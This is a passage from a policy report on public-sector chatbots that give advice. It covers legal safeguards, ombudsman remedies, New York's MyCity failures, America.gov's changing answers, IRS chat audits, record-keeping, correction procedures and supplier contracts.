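| Finnish section 6a | Automated advice | Contact with staff and a copy of the chat | Both |

The Finnish rule requires an authority to check the content in advance, so it can't use a language model that writes its own replies. The 2026 bill would remove that barrier from 1 January 2027, or as soon as possible afterwards. Authorities would instead have to assess how likely wrong answers are and whom they would harm, watch the chatbot in use, and name the people responsible for each duty.

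The bill would also change the right to reach a person. At present, an authority must offer human contact alongside its automated advice. The new text would require it to offer human advice generally, which Valtioneuvosto describes as a broader duty. The duty is broader for people who never use the chatbot, but it could be weaker for someone in the middle of a chat, who would get human advice through the same channels as everyone else and might have to join a phone queue. Neither version requires staff to reply immediately or the authority to pass on the transcript, though users could save the chat and send it themselves.

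Austria's new law has a stronger safeguard for people who receive an automated decision. Governing coalition members explained in a debate reported by APA-OTS that an objection within two weeks cancels the decision, and an official then decides the case afresh. The person doesn't have to show that the machine was wrong. A Green member complained that the authorities, rather than parliament, would choose where to automate, and that the law left open who was responsible for mistakes.

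### Complaints to an ombudsman

When nobody has made a decision, a complaint is often the only formal remedy. Commenting on the draft bill, Finland's Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman, Susanna Lindroos-Hovinheimo, asked what protection people would have if an AI answer was wrong but no individual was at fault (Eduskunnan oikeusasiamiehen kanslia, 2026). She noted that since advice can't normally be appealed, the main remedies would probably be complaints to the authorities and to the officials who oversee the legality of government, including the Ombudsman.

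In Britain, having no decision to appeal helps the woman in Leeds complain to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who generally can't investigate a matter that the person could take to a tribunal. The ombudsman can ask for the chatbot's records and find out whether other people received the same answer. One complaint could then lead the department to correct a fault that had misled thousands of people.

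A person can complain to the Parliamentary Ombudsman only if she knows that something went wrong. She also needs an MP to refer her complaint, normally within a year of learning about the problem. The Ombudsman can't open an investigation without a complaint, so a chatbot that quietly discouraged people from claiming could go unnoticed for a long time.

Ombudsmen in some other countries can investigate without waiting for a complaint. Demokraatti's *Tutkinta käyntiin* (2026) reports that Lindroos-Hovinheimo opened an inquiry on her own initiative into Humppila, a Finnish municipality that had given AI some of the work of its administrative and technical directors. She wants to know which tasks the AI performs and who is responsible for its decisions, and does not suspect misconduct. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman can also start its own investigations, and in 2025 reported that an automated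 system had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 jobseekers. That case involved decisions, but the same power would allow an ombudsman to investigate advice, for example by asking a benefits chatbot a few hundred test questions before any user discovers a mistake.

The United States has no general federal ombudsman. Taxpayers can turn to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, and people with other problems often ask their member of Congress to contact the agency. When a user reports a wrong answer, a government chatbot in any country should name the right complaints body and link to it, because an apology from the chatbot can easily leave the user thinking they have already complained.

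### Do chatbots free staff for hard cases?

Agencies argue that if a chatbot answers the simple questions, staff will have more time for people like Ruth. According to Demokraatti's *Tekoäly valtaa terveydenhoitoa* (2026), a Finnish government bill to automate the first assessment of patients' need for care aims to speed up access and give professionals more time to treat patients. Patients could still choose to be assessed by a professional, and the software would have to refer urgent or unclear cases to one.

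The argument is plausible, since many people contact an agency only to ask about opening hours or the progress of a payment. But giving easy calls to a chatbot reduces the workload of staff by less than it reduces the number of calls they take. Suppose staff can handle at most 10,000 calls a month, of which 7,000 are easy and take 5 minutes each and 3,000 are hard and take 20, for a total of 95,000 minutes. If a chatbot takes over 5,000 of the easy calls, staff take half as many calls, but their workload falls by only 26%, to 70,000 minutes.

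An agency that kept all its staff could spend about eight more minutes on each hard call. If it cut staff by half to match the fall in calls, it would be 22,500 minutes short, the time needed for 1,125 hard calls. People with difficult cases would then be worse off than before, even though the chatbot worked as planned. The calculation leaves out the staff time needed to supervise the chatbot and fix its mistakes.

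There is little evidence that agencies reinvest the time they save. Demokraatti's *Lakineuvostolta kritiikkiä hoitotarpeen arvioinnin automatisoinnille* (2026) reports that in July the council that reviews Finnish bills criticised the draft on care assessments. The draft had no figures for the expected savings, or for the cost of investment, maintenance and supervision. Valtioneuvosto is more candid about the purpose of the bill on automated advice, citing a working group's view that new technology could help maintain current service levels despite staff cuts.

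The Finnish government has also proposed a bill to close a general advice service that helps people find the right authority. The service supplements authorities' own advice, and the agency that runs it would then concentrate on helping people use digital services. In the debate in the Eduskunta, Finland's parliament, the opposition member Vesa Kallio called the bill a savings law. People who don't know which office to ask are among those who most need help from a person, so closing the service is at odds with the promise of more help for hard cases.

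American agencies have shrunk too. The National Taxpayer Advocate reported that the IRS lost about a quarter of its workforce in the first half of 2025, and SSA announced that year that it would cut its staff from about 57,000 to 50,000. These figures show that an agency can add automation while losing the people who were supposed to take the hard cases, though they don't show that chatbots replaced anyone, because the administration was cutting staff across the government.

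An agency that makes the argument should start publishing figures before the chatbot launches, showing how long users wait after a handover, how many transfers reach a person and how much time staff spend on complex cases. It should also postpone staff cuts until those figures improve, because it can switch off a faulty chatbot in an afternoon but needs months to train a benefits adviser.

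## Keeping records, auditing the chatbot and correcting wrong answers

New York City kept its MyCity chatbot running for 22 months after reporters showed that it was telling businesses they could do things that were illegal. The mistakes were easy to find and widely publicised, but the city had no reliable measure of how often the chatbot was wrong and apparently no rule for when to withdraw it.

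### MyCity from launch to removal

Mayor Eric Adams announced New York City's chatbot in October 2023, although the city's auditors date its launch to September. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was supposed to give business owners reliable information from more than 2,000 of the city's web pages. On 29 March 2024 The Markup, a non-profit newsroom, and its local partner THE CITY published the results of their tests. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) recounts that the chatbot told reporters employers could take workers' tips, businesses could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. The law forbids all three, though landlords may refuse vouchers in rare cases.

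The correct rules were easy to find. New York passed its law on cash in 2020, and Quartz pointed out that, according to the city's website, landlords have generally been barred from refusing tenants on rental assistance since 2008. A lawyer with twenty yes-or-no questions about wages, cash and rent would probably have found these errors in an hour, so the first control to fail was testing before launch. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), the office that built the chatbot gave auditors a one-page summary of a 2023 test, which lacked the detail to show whether anyone had checked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers.

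The city then failed to stop answers it knew were wrong. Adams conceded that the chatbot was "wrong in some areas" (Brooklyn Eagle, *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*, 2024) but kept it online while staff worked on repairs. The city added a notice that the chatbot was a beta product and that its replies should not be used as legal or professional advice. But when a reporter asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes. The city could instead have shown fixed text written by lawyers to anyone who asked about tips, cash or vouchers, and left the rest of the service running.

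Users may take much longer to notice a wrong answer from the chatbot than a mistake on MapQuest, the online map service to which one of the mayor's advisers compared it. MapQuest made mistakes in its early days and improved with time, and a driver with a bad map soon sees that the road isn't there. A restaurant owner who keeps the staff's tips on the chatbot's advice may not learn for years that the answer was wrong, and the staff lose the money in the meantime.

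The city's corrections were not thorough either. A tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if their landlord didn't make repairs, and got a firm "no". Reporters later typed the same question twice and got two very different replies. The city improved some answers and seemed to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would answer, then widened it again in March 2025 to cover general city services. When auditors asked about business trash disposal, the chatbot replied that it covered only New York City government topics, but it gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. It also failed to help someone looking for a summer camp for a "kid 5 year old", but gave plenty of information for a "5 year old kid". Staff should have retested the chatbot after each change, using the same questions in several wordings.

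New York City's monitoring overstated the chatbot's accuracy. The city's technology office claimed that more than 95% of answers were accurate, but it had divided by the number of questions with a recorded answer rather than the number people had asked. The city's comptroller recalculated the August 2025 rates as between 84.8% and 92.7%, and noted that the office had also left out replies it had marked as having room for improvement.

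The office and the auditors also disagreed about user feedback. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and rated 70 of the replies, 50 of them negatively. The office divided the 50 negative ratings by the total number of questions and got a little over 2%, while the auditors divided them by the 70 ratings and got 71%. Neither figure is an error rate, because users who didn't rate a reply may have been satisfied or may have given up, and unhappy users are probably more likely to leave a rating. To measure the error rate, the city needed lawyers to check a random sample of answers.

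The city shut down the chatbot to save money, and might have kept it running if its finances had been healthier. In late January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had seen the press coverage and suggested the chatbot as a possible saving, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). By 4 February the city had taken it down and posted a note that the beta test had ended. Officials had told the auditors only months earlier that they had no plans to move it out of beta.

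The Markup reports no attempt to tell earlier users which answers had been wrong. An owner who read in 2024 that shops could refuse cash would not have learned from the closing note that this answer was wrong. The city hasn't abandoned the technology, and City & State New York's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) describes a mayor under pressure both to use more of it and to restrict it.

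### What to record about each answer

Without a record, neither a claimant nor a court can establish what a chatbot told someone. Asking the chatbot again is a poor substitute, as the example of the tenants' lawyer showed. Nora saved a copy of the chat that gave her the wrong deadline, but most people won't do this, and an agency may reasonably suspect that a screenshot has been edited.

| What to record | What it helps to establish |
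|---|---|
| The question and any earlier messages the chatbot used | Whether the person supplied the relevant facts |
| The reply as displayed, with its links, buttons and warnings | What the person actually saw, including whether a claim button was missing |
| The passages the search returned and their dates | Whether the fault lay in the page, the search or the model |
| The versions of the model, the instructions and the software | When the fault began and who else it may have affected |
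| The time, and whether the reply was a stored copy | Which rules were in force and which version wrote the reply |

The versions are easy to overlook because users don't see them. If an agency has Nora's transcript but not the instructions in force that day, it can confirm that she received a wrong deadline but can't tell whether the fault lasted an hour or a year. Staff can store each version once and record its number in every conversation that used it, which takes little space.

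The National Archives, which regulates US federal records, gave agencies some guidance on AI in an August 2026 memo. FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* reports that, under the memo, using AI does not in itself create a federal record, but agencies should keep AI material if they rely on it in a decision, use it for official business, circulate it to others or put it into an agency system. A chatbot's answer to a member of the public on a government website looks like official business, and the chatbot's instructions look like the prompts "used for official purposes" that agencies must keep. But each agency decides what counts as a record, and the memo's examples are mostly about staff using AI at their desks, so an agency could argue that the memo doesn't cover public chats.

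Agencies don't have to preserve commercial software that they haven't significantly modified. This is sensible, since no agency could archive Gemini. But the exact model that gave a disputed answer may no longer exist by the time of a hearing, which makes the transcript even more important.

### Privacy and the length of time to keep a conversation

Keeping a complete log would also be dangerous. People tell benefits chatbots about illnesses, debts and relatives without visas, and many would stop asking if they thought police or immigration officers might read the conversation later.

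America.gov's privacy notice promises that the AI providers do not keep users' questions or the answers, according to 鲍's Chinese news report on the launch, *特朗普推出AI政府门户America.gov，签署行政令要求各机构90天内整合接入*. The site may cache answers for up to two hours, storing copies so that it can show them again without rerunning the model.

The two-hour limit applies to the cache and doesn't show whether GSA, which operates the site, keeps a separate log. The White House has given no further details of how it protects users' information, 鲍 reports. If the cached copy were the only one, someone who received a wrong answer would have no official evidence of it after two hours.

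GSA has been clearer about USAi, its AI platform for federal staff. Each agency's administrators can access their own logs for a limited time before automatic deletion, and agencies can use these for audits and to meet their records duties. An inspector can therefore trace a question about pension rules that an official asks USAi, but it isn't clear that an inspector could do the same when a pensioner asks a government chatbot.

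The executive order behind America.gov also says GSA's site must not create "a centralized Federal system of records" on Americans, as quoted by Stan (2026) in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*. The Privacy Act defines a system of records as a group of records from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name or another personal identifier. If the order uses the phrase the same way, GSA could arguably keep a log that staff can search only by date, topic and version. This will get harder in 2027, when people start to sign in to submit forms.

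Removing personal details before storage helps, but data protection law still applies. The *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice* treats the filtering of personal data as processing, which needs a legal basis. Filtering can also destroy evidence that an answer was wrong. If the software deletes "my son gets a disability benefit" from Ruth's question about the heating grant, a wrong answer will look right in the log.

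One way around this is to let the user hold the sensitive part. At the end of a chat the software could offer a dated copy and run its text through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the text. The agency stores only the code. If Nora later produces her copy, staff run it through the same function and compare the results. A match proves the copy is genuine. (The copy should also contain a long random number, or somebody could test guesses at a short conversation until one matched.)

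But this protects only people who save their copy, and the agency can't search the codes to find others who got the same wrong answer, so it still needs to keep some text itself. Nora discovered her mistake 55 days after the chat, and the woman in Leeds might not discover hers for a year or more. As a reasonable compromise, the agency could keep conversations for two years, remove names, addresses and account numbers but leave in the facts that affect eligibility, and bar the use of these records for enforcement. Version records contain nothing personal, so the agency could keep those for at least six years, the usual time limit for negligence claims in England.

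### How America.gov's answers changed

America.gov's first two days show how hard it is for outsiders to reconstruct a change in a chatbot's answers. When Associated Press reporters asked about the 2020 election on 29 September 2026, the day of the launch, the chatbot answered that official federal sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the outcome. While President Trump was still speaking at the launch event, it began replying to questions on the same subject that it couldn't answer "political questions". It gave the same response to questions about Trump's impeachments and criminal convictions (Weissert, 2026, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*).

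At about 9:15 the next morning, Lotz asked the chatbot who won the 2020 election and it refused to answer, while a colleague in Arkansas was told that Biden had won (Lotz, *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*, 2026). Rewording the question sometimes changed the response. By the time Lotz's article appeared that afternoon, the chatbot was again giving Lotz answers like those from just after the launch. Throughout this period, it continued to contradict the president on other subjects. When asked that day whether inflation under Biden was the worst ever, it answered no and cited official price data (The Straits Times, *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump*, 2026).

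Nobody outside the government has established the cause. Fortune's headline on the Associated Press story blamed the White House, but the story reports only that the answers changed. The White House said that the site "will continue to be updated", and GSA did not immediately answer questions about its guardrails. Someone may have edited the instructions. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the government's personnel office, suggested some innocent explanations to Lotz. The model might, by chance, treat a borderline question as political one time and not the next, Gemini and Grok might handle the question differently, or users might have seen cached replies.

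The cache is probably not the whole explanation. If staff had made a single change on the Tuesday afternoon, the old answers would have expired that evening, hours before the mixed results of the next morning. However, a cache could make a chance refusal look like policy, because if the software stored the refusal, everyone served from that copy would get the same answer for up to two hours.

GSA could settle such questions with a public log of changes. GOV.UK guidance pages carry dated update notes, and a chatbot's operator could post similar notes whenever it changes the model, the sources or the subjects the chatbot declines. An entry might read "29 September, 15:40: the chatbot no longer answers questions about past elections", followed by the reason and the official responsible. The operator needn't publish the chatbot's full instructions, because they might help people trick the chatbot,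 but it should keep them for auditors.

A change log records only the changes staff made on purpose. To detect other changes, the operator could ask the chatbot the same 200 questions every night, 20 times each, with caching turned off, and publish the results. If the chatbot declined a question once in 20 attempts on Monday and 18 times on Tuesday, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. An overnight change in an answer about disability benefits, with no change in the law, would matter more than a change in an answer about election results, which people can look up elsewhere.

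### The Treasury's audit of IRS chats

Agencies also need to check the data they keep. In June 2026, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) reported on the chat services of the IRS unit that collects debts and overdue returns. The unit offers a scripted chatbot, backed by live chat with staff. TIGTA found that the unit had logged hundreds of thousands of live chats but had no performance measures for them, and that it made live chat permanent in June 2025 without assessing whether it worked.

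Much of the data was wrong. One report showed a member of staff handling 603 chats at once, although the system allowed only three. Officials thought staff were leaving finished chats open, and that the software counted these as active until it closed them automatically after four hours. The reports for 2023 and 2024 listed 635,684 codes for how chats ended but only 613,056 chats, because staff had sometimes chosen several codes and sometimes none. Managers knew the numbers didn't match but hadn't investigated why.

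The auditors' most striking figure comes from these codes. They classed 345,503 of the 635,684 entries, or 54%, as unresolved.

| How the chat ended | Number, 2023 and 2024 |
|---|---|
| The taxpayer left before reaching anyone | 136,838 |
| The taxpayer or the member of staff left, or the connection failed | 127,288 |
| Staff told the taxpayer to phone instead | 81,377 |

The auditors warned that they couldn't determine the exact number. If the surplus codes were the only fault, the true share would be between 53% and 56%, so double counting alone has little effect. The definitions have a larger one. The IRS doesn't count people who leave the queue, and without them the share falls to about 42%. Some of those who disconnected may already have had their answer. But the IRS also counts a chat as resolved if staff only referred the person to another part of the agency. The figures cover chats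 with staff, so they don't measure the chatbot's error rate.

In March 2025, the auditors followed 206 paths through the chatbot's menus and judged 29 of the responses (14%) inadequate. Some led to broken links, and one offered a form to download with no instructions for filling it in. Typing certain terms brought up programming code. The auditors didn't need sophisticated testing to find these problems. The IRS has since reported that it fixed the links.

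At the end of a session, the chatbot asked two survey questions and thanked users for feedback that would help improve the service. When the auditors requested the results, officials told them that nobody collected or reviewed the answers. An agency that ignores its survey misses an easy way to detect faults, and in this case it was also untrue to tell taxpayers that their feedback would help improve the service.

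### Public registers of government AI

These auditors had legal powers to demand documents, but everyone else depends on what agencies publish. Many governments now keep registers of the AI they use. American agencies compile yearly inventories. Britain expects central departments to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that deals directly with the public, as GDS did for GOV.UK Chat. Canadian departments must publish their impact assessments, but this duty may not cover a chatbot that only gives information. Helsinki has listed several of its chatbots in a register since 2020.

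*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the IRS's inventory of AI uses. The inventory had grown from 10 uses in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. The public could see fewer than half of them, because 65 were too sensitive to publish or exempt as research. More than a quarter of the entries didn't explain how the use was meant to benefit the agency.

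Some tools were missing altogether from the IRS's AI inventory, including several that contractors had supplied to help build criminal cases. GAO recommended that the IRS find all its contracts involving AI and tell the people who manage them about the inventory rules, and the IRS agreed. Government chatbots often come from suppliers too, so an inventory could easily omit one in the same way.

A scripted chatbot like the IRS's debt-collection one may not count as AI, so an inventory might also omit it, even though its broken links affected taxpayers. It would be better to register every chatbot that answers the public, whatever technology it uses.

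Even a complete register would have done little for MyCity's users. A yearly entry could have accurately described the city's chatbot for businesses, built on Microsoft's service, while the chatbot was giving unlawful advice. The useful entries for someone who doubts an answer are the latest test results by topic, the log of changes, the known errors and the name of the official in charge.

### What to do when an answer is wrong

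Suppose a welfare adviser reports on 1 June that a benefits chatbot is telling people with savings that they can't get Attendance Allowance. Staff confirm the error and trace it to a software update on 3 March, 90 days earlier.

They should stop the wrong answer within the hour, without waiting to find the cause. The quickest way is to block generated replies about Attendance Allowance and instead show fixed text that gives the correct rule and a link to the claim form. They also have to clear the cache, or the old reply could keep appearing. Before repairing anything, they should save a copy of the current instructions and index, because the repair will overwrite that evidence.

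Next, staff have to find the people who received the wrong answer. A search for "£16,000" would miss replies that said only "your savings are too high". A more reliable search would look for every conversation about Attendance Allowance in which the software retrieved the Universal Credit passage. If 40 people a day asked about the allowance, there would be 3,600 conversations to search, of which perhaps 900 used the wrong passage. At two minutes each, staff could read those 900 in 30 hours, and might find 600 false denials.

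Suppose 240 of those 600 people had signed in or left contact details. The department should write to them at once, because if half of the 600 would otherwise have successfully claimed £75 a week, those 300 people together lose £22,500 for each week of delay. The department should admit the mistake, give the correct rule and explain how to claim. It shouldn't mention an illness or name the benefit in an email that a relative might open.

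The other 360 are harder to reach. The department can put a notice on the chatbot's opening screen and on the Attendance Allowance page, and send it to advice charities and local newspapers. If the chatbot gave each user a dated code to protect the date of first contact, people could also enter that code on a web page to learn whether their answer was affected. The notice has to be specific. "Some answers may have been inaccurate" would be too vague to help the woman in Leeds, as MyCity's closing note was for New York's shopkeepers.

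Wrong answers sometimes harm people who never used the chatbot. When MyCity told employers that they could take workers' tips, the workers bore the loss. A landlord who believed its answer that he could refuse tenants with housing vouchers would have harmed tenants who had no idea why they were refused. A correction sent only to business owners would not reach these workers and tenants. The city could also have sent notices to unions and tenants' groups, and told its inspectors to ask about the months when the chatbot gave these answers.

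Staff should then reopen cases without waiting for people to ask. Some of the 600 may have claimed later and lost payments for the weeks in between, and officials may have repeated the chatbot's mistake in a formal refusal. The department should backdate claims or revise decisions where the law allows, and can start the compensation process itself where it doesn't. If the chatbot had instead wrongly told people "yes", the department should hold off penalties and recovery of overpayments until someone has checked what each person was told.

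The team that launched a chatbot shouldn't decide alone whether to withdraw the whole service. A single fault with a known cause rarely justifies withdrawal, since thousands of people would lose correct answers on other subjects. Withdrawal is much easier to justify if the same kind of error returns after a repair, staff can't tell how far it spread, or they can't block a topic without shutting down everything. By that standard, New York City should probably have suspended its MyCity chatbot in April 2024, when it was still giving unlawful answers days after the city knew about them. An agency should write down its standard before launch, because officials who have just praised a new service in public will find it hard to set one afterwards.

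### Supplier contracts that make correction possible

Most of these steps depend on software the agency doesn't own, so it needs the right to carry them out. The IRS audit shows the problems that arise without that right. The auditors could not get data from before February 2023 because the supplier had programmed the system to report only the last 18 months. TIGTA reports that the IRS asked the supplier in July 2025 to find the cause of the faulty timings, and that the two were still looking in December.

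A contract should let the agency decide how long logs are kept and export them in full, in a usable format, at any time. It should also let agency staff block a topic without asking the supplier. Repair deadlines should be in the contract too, and might be two working days for a confirmed false denial and two weeks for a broken link.

The contract should have a separate clause requiring the supplier to give notice, say 30 days, before it replaces or alters the model, and to keep the old version available for a few months so that staff can compare the two and investigate past errors. Since agencies don't have to archive commercial models, those months may be their only chance to rerun a disputed question on the model that answered it. An agency that buys access through a reseller should check that the reseller can meet these terms, because the company that makes the model may not have promised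 the reseller the same.

A supplier's promise to retain nothing, like the one reported for America.gov, is good for privacy and should stay. But it leaves the agency with the only copy of the records, so the contract has to ensure that the agency's own log works from the first day. Auditors, ombudsmen and courts should have access to that log and to the supplier's test results, in confidence where necessary. The police force in *Bridges* lost its case partly because a manufacturer wouldn't disclose its training data. An agency can avoid this problem by settling, before it signs the contract, what the supplier must disclose.

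Payment is an agency's best leverage over a supplier. New York's technology office paid one contractor $2.5 million for plans and designs for the wider MyCity portal, but produced no evidence that it had received the detailed project plans or cost estimates specified in the contracts, according to the New York City Comptroller. The office replied that it had never expected a final plan because it was developing the portal in stages. Software is commonly built this way, and an agency can still withhold part of each payment until the current stage passes its accuracy tests. The contract should also let the agency suspend or end the service without penalty, and require the supplier to pay for finding and notifying people who received wrong answers when the supplier was at fault.

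A small council buying a standard product won't get all of this by asking. It could buy jointly with other councils, or choose a product with fewer features and better logs. It also needs staff who can read those logs, because a right to inspect a supplier's system is little use to an agency if nobody there can exercise it. Agencies can lose such staff. GAO found that one IRS research group lost 63 people with AI experience in the 2025 staff cuts.
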